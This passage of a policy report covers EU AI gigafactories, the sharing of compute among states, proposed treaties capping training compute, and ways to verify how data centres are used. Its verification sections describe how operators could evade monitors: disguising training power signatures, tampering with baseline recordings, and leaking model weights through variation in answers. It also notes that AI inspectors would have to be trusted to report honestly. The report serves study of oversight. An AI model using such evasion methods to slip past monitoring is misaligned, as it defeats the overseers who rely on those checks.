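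By then 18 member states had signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain backed plans for the largest sites. Since the EU plans only three sites of this size, at least two of the five countries may not get one unless some share a project.

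Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none. Bidders still had three weeks and usually submit late, so the lack of bids was less serious than it sounds. A more significant delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments had not finished their budget procedures.

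The deadline for the large sites has reportedly been extended again, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a news agency report based on unnamed sources, says that bidders needed more time. So as of early December 2026, EuroHPC has not chosen any gigafactories.

Demand is another worry. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that the head of Deutsche Telekom has set conditions for bidding because the tender promises too little use of the site. The company is doubling the number of chips at its AI data centre in Munich, which has sold out. Companies may prefer to expand in steps of 20 MW as customers arrive rather than commit to a site several times larger.

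The Commission wants the gigafactories to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Owners have up to 18 months to set up the first phase, so medium sites that win contracts in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. Their expansion depends on a budget that the EU has yet to adopt.

### Dividing the time among three states

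Suppose that states A, B and C pay 50%, 30% and 20% of the cost of a joint site with 100,000 H100s. They could divide the computing time by contribution, or let an expert panel award it to the best projects. Suppose also that B has the strongest researchers and would win 60% of the panel's awards.

| State | Share of cost | Time by contribution | Time by merit | Half by each rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
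| A | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 10% | 15% |

If the site costs $1 billion a year, the merit rule makes A pay $500 million for computing time that cost $300 million to provide, and C pay $200 million for time that cost $100 million. Taxpayers in A and C are in effect giving B $300 million a year, which A's parliament will soon question. The panel will also come under pressure, since each state will want its own experts on it. Companies may also refuse to show their training plans to experts from a rival country.

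Dividing computing time by contribution avoids the subsidy but can waste some of that time. C's best laboratory may need 40% of the year's computing time and get only 20%, while A's agencies leave some of their half unused. The states will also argue over the value of contributions in kind. If C provides land and electricity, and a higher valuation of these raised its share from 20% to 25%, it would gain the equivalent of 18 more days a year on the whole site.

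A small contributor does better with a share of the time than with a share of the chips. C could have 20,000 chips all year or all 100,000 for 73 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month on the full cluster, so C could complete two in its 73 days. On 20,000 chips, each run would take about five months. The countries would then argue over scheduling instead, because if A goes first and uses its half of the year in one block, C waits six months while its competitors elsewhere move ahead.

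A mixed rule can keep everyone in. If λ is the part of the time that the states divide by contribution, then:

state's share = λ × contribution + (1 − λ) × merit award

Suppose A would leave if it got less than 45%. Then 0.5λ + 0.3(1 − λ) must be at least 0.45, so λ must be at least 0.75. At λ = 0.75, B gets 37.5% and C gets 17.5%. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, uses a mixture of this kind. EuroHPC controls about half the computing time and awards it through calls for proposals, while the countries that helped pay for the machine divide the other half according to their contributions.

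Intelsat's method would instead adjust the payments. If B used 60% of the computing time this year, it would pay 60% of the costs next year. This is fair, but if votes are proportional to payments, B would also gain control.

A state's influence isn't always proportional to its votes. If votes are proportional to the original contributions and decisions need more than half the votes, A can block any decision but needs either B or C to pass one. B and C therefore have equal influence, although B pays 50% more than C. With one vote per state, B and C could together outvote A, which pays as much as both of them combined.

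### Training across linked sites

Linked national sites would avoid some of these disputes, but only if they can work as one machine. In the usual training method, each group of chips processes different data, and after each step all the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights. Combining them takes very little time inside a building, but between countries it can take longer than the computing.

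If two sites train a model with a trillion weights together and exchange a two-byte correction for each weight at every step, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. That takes 16 seconds over a connection of one trillion bits per second. If a step takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites exchange corrections only afterwards, the chips are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or more than 60% of the time.

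In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In experiments with small language models, DiLoCo worked as well as constant exchange, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, an exchange after every 500 steps would add 16 seconds to 5,000 seconds of computing, or about 0.3%.

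Real networks lose more computing time. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread across three continents. The chips were idle 17% of the time, compared with 4% when all of them were in the United States. For a site that earns $2.4 billion a year, that would mean losing roughly $400 million rather than $100 million. Fast dedicated cables would probably reduce these losses. But INTELLECT-1 needed only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, so it doesn't show how much a frontier run would lose.

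Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its data centres in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft linked its sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for joint training. Each company owned all of its sites, which had similar equipment and were connected by private cables. If states linked data centres with different chips bought at different times, they would have to give the slowest site less work or wait for it whenever the sites exchanged training updates.

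Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep a small performance advantage. They point to work by the University of Bristol and the French computing agency GENCI on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Federated learning would suit hospitals in several countries that can't pool patient records. The security problem remains, because in most such methods every site holds a full copy of the model, and any host government could keep its copy if it left the partnership.

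EuroHPC requires fast fibre links between the sites of a cross-border gigafactory, but the smaller sites are mainly for backup, specialised work and load balancing. These tasks need far less coordination between sites than a single training run would.

### Access for poorer countries

Few low-income countries could pay for a meaningful share of a pooled site, so several proposals would have others pay on their behalf. In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would take contributions of money or computing time. At a summit in India in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for such a fund. At that stage the fund was still an appeal for voluntary contributions.

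If the fund spent all $3 billion on computing at the Carnegie model's starting rents, it could rent 25 MW for five years. Split equally among 40 countries, that capacity would give each about 600 H100-equivalents. Universities could use these to adapt existing models to local languages or run medical research, but not to train a frontier model. The real amount would be smaller, because the fund is also meant to build skills and data.

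Other funds have broader aims. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments and their partners endorsed a proposed Africa AI Fund, which would aim to raise $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. Current AI, a foundation that France and several partners launched in February 2025, started with $400 million, but it supports open data and software as well as computing.

Renting existing capacity would help poorer countries soonest, because they would not need to finance a building or wait for a grid connection. But the donors would keep control and could stop paying. A country could protect itself by signing a multi-year contract in its own name, as Mistral's customers have done in France.

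Export rules could also be an obstacle. The November 2026 limit on remote access, about 760 H100s without a licence, also covers companies from Haiti, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because these countries are under an American arms embargo. A data centre outside the United States that served several such countries for the fund could exceed that limit. Europe's gigafactories may be closed to many of the same users, since no African country belongs to Pax Silica or the OECD and only a few have research agreements with the EU that would make them eligible.

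## Treaties that would limit or monitor large amounts of compute

The MAGIC proposal would let only one international institution develop advanced AI, but it left open how governments would enforce a ban on everyone else. Researchers and campaigners have since drafted treaties that try to enforce such a ban through rules on compute, but governments have not agreed to any of them.

Most of the drafts follow the same design. Each state declares its AI chips and keeps them in registered data centres, where monitors check what the chips are doing. Members refuse to sell chips to states outside the agreement. This gives states a reason to join, since an outsider couldn't replace its chips when they became outdated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring declared chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden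 ones.

### The MIRI draft, article by article

The most detailed text is the fifteen-article draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe.

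In Article I of the draft treaty, the parties promise not to develop artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system has this ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

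Article III sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, which acts by consensus. A technical body under a director-general runs the agreement day to day, and either country can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days without the Council's approval. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, needs a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest one similar to its existing arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on nuclear weapons, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

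Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Existing models stay legal, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

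A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, and leading runs are now more than a hundred times larger. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a few hours. Inspectors who visit only occasionally would easily miss such a short run, so the next three articles control the chips themselves.

Article V gives each party 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about as much power as 13 American homes. The American rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner below the limit could do small experiments but would struggle to complete a banned run. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are, but smaller clusters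 may have to move into a larger site, where their owners would use them remotely. Parties update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Article VI extends the tracking back to the factories. Parties could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent even between parties, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Under Article VII, monitors would continuously check how declared chips are used, and any chips they could not check would have to be switched off.

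Articles VIII and IX would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Each government would set up an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers. The nearest precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory.

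The remaining articles mostly cover suspected violations and changes to the agreement. Article X protects whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspect sites. The Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Both would therefore keep using their own intelligence services. Article XI gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and Article XII permits force as a last resort. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the thresholds need to change. Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement, and Article XV lets a party leave with a year's notice if it gives up its large chip clusters.

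### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes regulating the largest training runs instead of banning them. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. To encourage countries to comply, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

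Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA dates from 1957, the NPT followed about ten years later, and the model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s. The AI agency could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The chip agreement could start with a register based on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

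The two plans treat China differently. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of mutual antagonism, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Common standards among allies would still make their laboratories safer, but a ban would be much less effective if a major developer ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

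### A pause built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on hardware. A chip could come with a fixed allowance of computation and, once that was used up, stop working until a regulator renewed its licence. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards and set production quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines.

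A software update could add the licensing to existing chips within about a year, but a well-resourced owner might be able to defeat it. Tamper-proof versions need several more years of research. The pause would therefore depend at first on the same inspections and export controls as the other plans.

### Why the thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand

The table also includes two plans not discussed above, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The figures for both come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Some plans also limit processing speed, and the last column shows that limit as an equivalent number of H100s.

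| Plan | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (an example) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed from 100 H100s, banned above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed from 1,000 H100s, banned above 100,000 |
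| Belfield | No ban | About 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | None |

Koopmanschap and Barten write that the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a ban at 10^25 FLOP, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as one often cited in regulatory proposals.

Part of the difference reflects how much further each plan would let AI develop. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would let licensed developers carry out training runs several times larger than 10^26, while a limit of 10^24 would hold new models to a hundredth of 10^26. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the lower figure is deliberately cautious. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error at predicting text falls as compute grows, assuming that algorithms and data stay the same, but they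 can't predict which dangerous abilities will appear.

They don't stay the same. By the estimate that MIRI uses, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and more recent data suggest an even faster fall. If C is the size of a training run and t the number of years from now, then:

equivalent size today = C × 3ᵗ

MIRI assumes that a treaty would take one or two years to come into force. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would need up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. At the same rate, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest bans equals a little over six years of progress. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how long the treaty has to last and whether it also slows research.

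The plans also count compute differently. *Keep the Future Human* includes the computation used to prepare the training data, even when another AI model prepared it. Scher and colleagues count only the computation that adjusts the model's weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on text that an older model generated with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. By Aguirre's method, the total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over his limit, although the training itself used only a fifth of the amount allowed. His limit is therefore stricter for developers who rely heavily on AI-generated data.

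A high threshold is easier to enforce than a low one. MIRI accepts that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but gives this little weight. It also concedes that monitors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. This is a serious weakness of a low threshold, because states that evade the limit could get ahead of those that obey it.

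### The case for a limit

Scher and colleagues start from the risk that developers will build a system that is more capable than people and that nobody can control. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and developers can't reliably predict what it will do in new situations. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept that level of risk from a nuclear power station.

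That argument supports caution in general. The reason to limit compute in particular is that a developer can calculate it before training a model, and outsiders can check the figure if they can monitor the chips. The developer learns what the model can do only after training it, when somebody may already have stolen or released it.

Aguirre also argues that a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people can end in four ways: the racers stop, one wins and stops the others, they destroy one another's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. Rivals who expected to lose everything would attack before anyone could win, so Aguirre thinks that without an agreement the race ends in war or loss of control. This depends heavily on what governments believe, because they have much less reason to attack if they expect advanced AI to spread gradually, as most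 technologies have. But a government can't be sure what its rival believes, and some risk of war remains even if the fear of losing everything is mistaken.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes banning some AI development by international agreement, because developers could avoid a national ban by moving abroad. It leaves many other AI rules to individual countries. People who worry more about unemployment or terrorism than about runaway AI could support the same treaty, since a halt would also give governments time to deal with those problems.

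### What the world would give up

A halt could last for decades, and people would miss out on any benefits of better models. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and the end of the American lead, but argue that people could keep using existing models and that specialised research could continue. Most data centres would still be used, because inference already took up most AI compute in 2024.

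The reply is weaker for science and medicine, because exceptions for specialised systems preserve the benefits only if those benefits don't depend on better general-purpose models. The research ban would also conflict with efforts to save electricity. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, but Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient chips because they make a data centre easier to hide.

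### Who would control the controllers

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would decide which AI research is allowed worldwide. Other parties could propose amendments, but the Council could ignore those proposals and put its own amendments into effect without anyone else's consent. American and Chinese inspectors would also see the code and data used in every monitored training run.

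Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. The draft also forbids inspectors to take data away and allows the Council to add members. This may persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but to those who don't, the draft creates a definite concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. The Netherlands and South Korea would have particular reason to object, and could demand seats on the Council in return for cooperating, since the plan needs Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory.

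Belfield's chip agreement has a similar weakness. Like the NPT, it would allow some states to have a powerful technology and deny it to others. Belfield answers that export controls already do this, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded states a way in. That is a fair point about China, which currently cannot get unrestricted chips by meeting a set of safety standards. But Belfield's assurance that smuggling is relatively small now looks doubtful, given Epoch AI's later estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

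### Thresholds that go out of date

In comments on a draft report about AI policy in California, LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that thresholds based on training compute may become obsolete. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year, the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. After that, monitors would have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong.

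There are two main replies. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. This would keep the threshold up to date, but it wouldn't make small clusters easier to find. Scher and colleagues would slow the progress itself by restricting research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them working quietly on a new method would be hard to detect.

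A limit on training also does not cover improvements that come from letting a finished model compute for longer. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become much more capable since. If a model can do a large part of AI research, the treaty would also have to control inference, which would require far more intrusive monitoring.

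### Would the major powers agree?

Under a joint limit, the United States would give up its large lead in compute. China might find the limit easier to accept for that reason, but it would have to admit American inspectors to its most sensitive sites. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. He adds that American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Companies and armed forces in either country could therefore resist inspections.

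Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and suggest building up to the treaty in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their officials would then open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested ways to check compliance. Arms control has often developed this way, but the delay works against the treaty because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime.

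By late 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the early steps. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its own account, referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that this appeared in no written statement. The incident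 channel resembles part of the second stage of the MIRI plan, but the talks have not produced an agreed text, so they fall short of even the joint declaration in the first stage.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require them to do so, and a year would be very short for a treaty with inspections, given how long the nuclear agreements took.

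The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, places few obligations on its signatories. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. The call does not cap compute, and a cap within the six countries would have covered less than a fifth of the world's total.

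## Checking how declared data centres are used

A promise to stay below a training limit is worth little if other states can't check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state has described its computing work accurately, that the work is allowed, that its declared data centres do no other work, and that it has no hidden data centres. Inspectors can do the first three at declared sites, but finding hidden data centres needs different methods.

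Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and a 100 MW power supply. It reports that most of the chips process users' requests, some adapt existing models, and none are used for a large training run. Inspectors from a rival state want to know whether this is true.

### Counting the chips

The inspectors start with a registry that lists every chip, its owner and its location. At eight chips per server, the site should have 12,500 servers. The inspectors count them and check the identity of a random sample of chips. Ordinary serial numbers are too easy to fake, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving each chip a secret digital key or identifying it by a unique physical feature.

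The count shows that the declared chips were in the building that day. It doesn't show where they were a week earlier, whether there are more chips behind a locked door, or what any of them computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras and monitored gates could cover the time between visits, and the START nuclear treaty is a precedent for this. Inspectors could also check data centres for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

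### Confirming their location

A chip can also help prove its location remotely. The inspectors' server sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a server in Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

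Timing a chip's replies can rule out a distant country but can't identify the building the chip is in. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The test is also reliable only if nobody has extracted the chip's key, and Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could protect their keys against a determined state.

Companies are starting to use location checks for export controls. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to prove where their chips are with a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). A rival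 government might not trust an American company's tool in its own data centres.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for advanced chips. The American chip industry's main association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements but had never put this in writing.

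### Measuring electricity use

Training and inference use electricity differently. In a large training run, the chips pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference does not produce.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect the rhythm of AI training. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but in no more than 13% of runs monitored for a whole day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result, nearly doubling it in some cases and more than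 tripling it in others.

The five-minute test also wrongly detects training 1% of the time, which would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. For the day-long test, Kimpson and colleagues set the rate at 0.1%, or one false alarm per site every 1,000 days. Across the 93 large AI factories in the IEA's count, that would still mean one about every 11 days.

The meter detects training only by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can also set it off. Most of the simulations assume that the rhythm reaches the meter unchanged, but batteries on the site could smooth it. Inspectors would therefore want meters between the batteries and the servers.

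Sensors on individual chips give more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current in one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. A statistical model learned what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips that trigger alarms together.

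The method also depends on a complete, untampered recording of permitted work. Inspectors would notice an incomplete recording because the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly, but if the operator has tampered with the recording, the monitor may miss training without any warning.

### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to inspectors. Devices on the cables would calculate a hash of each batch of data, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data is altered and can't be used to reconstruct the content. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. They could later pick any hash and demand the matching data for a check in a secure facility.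 The operator couldn't alter the data in the meantime without being detected, because the new version wouldn't match the hash.

The operator and the inspectors don't have to trust each other's processors. Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre between two paths, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive but can't interfere with their copy. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers the device needs, which stops either from hiding messages in them.

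Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and their storage and cost figures are estimates. In their worst case, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, about 8,000 times as much as the simulation handled. Commercial equipment already performs some of the device's functions at 100 gigabits per second or more, and several devices could split the traffic. Disks to store a year's data would cost the operator about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

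The device would record only traffic between the data centre and the outside world. It wouldn't directly detect hidden work inside, but it would make the results hard to take out. Its designers leave several tasks to other methods:

- deciding whether the declared work is allowed
- re-running that work to check it
- making sure that no other communication route leaves the building
- finding undeclared data centres

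The design also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in. The largest remaining gap is in the answers that the site's models send to users. These answers vary slightly for innocent reasons, and information could be hidden in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at worst, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would close much of this gap.

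Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting traffic between chips instead of recording it. Operators would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. A group could answer text requests but couldn't exchange updates fast enough to join a conventional large training run. Inspectors could check the limits by looking at the network equipment, without seeing any code. However, training methods such as DiLoCo, which need far less communication, make these limits less reliable.

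### Sampling records and re-running work

Once the operator can no longer change its records, inspectors can test whether the records are true. To check part of a training run, they take a saved copy of the model, repeat the declared steps on the same data and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones. To check inference, they give the same model the same request and compare its answer with the recorded one.

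They only need to repeat a small sample. If a share p of the work segments breaks the rules and the inspectors check k segments at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of segments break the rules and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments, so large sites need about as many checks as small ones. Rarer violations require more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

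The example site has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, which inspectors could divide into 720,000 segments of 100 chip-hours. Re-running 300 of them would keep about 42 chips busy for a month. If 1% of the segments broke the rules, together they would provide enough compute for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. A test cluster with less than a thousandth of the site's capacity could therefore probably detect a run of that size, provided that re-running a segment that broke the rules always revealed the violation.

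If each check recognised only 80% of violations, the chance of detection would fall to 91%. Honest work can also fail the comparison, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. If this happened in one in 1,000 honest segments, a sample of 300 would contain at least one false mismatch 26% of the time. Inspectors can allow for small differences, but a larger allowance also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide violations.

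Re-running shows that the site could have produced the declared results in the declared way, but not that it did nothing else. To check that, inspectors have to add up the chip-hours that the verified work needed and compare them with the total available. If 5% of the month's chip-hours remained unexplained, the site could have carried out a secret run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 99% of the chip-hours. Even a 1% gap each month would add up to more than 10^25 FLOP over a year.

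Such precision is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues therefore think that checks from outside the chip work best when a small unexplained share of the computation doesn't matter. This is another reason a high treaty threshold is easier to enforce than a low one.

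### Protecting secrets during inspections

Inspectors need the model's weights, code and data to re-run work, and they could copy them. Customers' requests may contain medical or business secrets, and a military user may not want to reveal that it uses the site. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may come to guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

One proposed solution is a small neutral data centre, or "trusted cluster", for the tests. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and secure the computers, so they know the tests are genuine. The inspected state supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the building. Ideally, each test would send out only "pass" or "fail". Three hundred answers contain 300 bits, while a model with a trillion two-byte weights contains 16 trillion, so the inspectors couldn't smuggle a model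 out in their results.

The neutral site may need the same kind of chip as the original, and one side may suspect the other of having hidden something in the chip's design. Software could imitate the chips instead, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Restrictions on inspectors would also help. Nuclear arms control inspectors have escorts, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI inspectors could live on site with limited contact with their home country. AI systems might eventually replace some human inspectors, which would let the operator erase an AI's memory after an inspection, but both sides would first have to trust the AI to report honestly.

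Military work is probably the hardest to check, because a state may refuse to describe it. A treaty could exempt the chips involved, but exempting 5% of the example site would leave 5,000 H100s unchecked. Limiting the links between exempt chips would make a large training run much harder without requiring the military to reveal its code, but it wouldn't show what the military used its models for.

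### Checks built into the chips

Chips could also do some of the checking. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential Computing lets an agreed program use encrypted data that nobody else can read. With both features, a chip could sign a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data, without revealing either. A more ambitious design would block forbidden work, but this would give whoever controlled the approvals a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

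The main problem is security. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in products of this type made by Intel and AMD. Most AI chips also lack a separate section for security, and manufacturers can't fix hardware flaws after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly as many data centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

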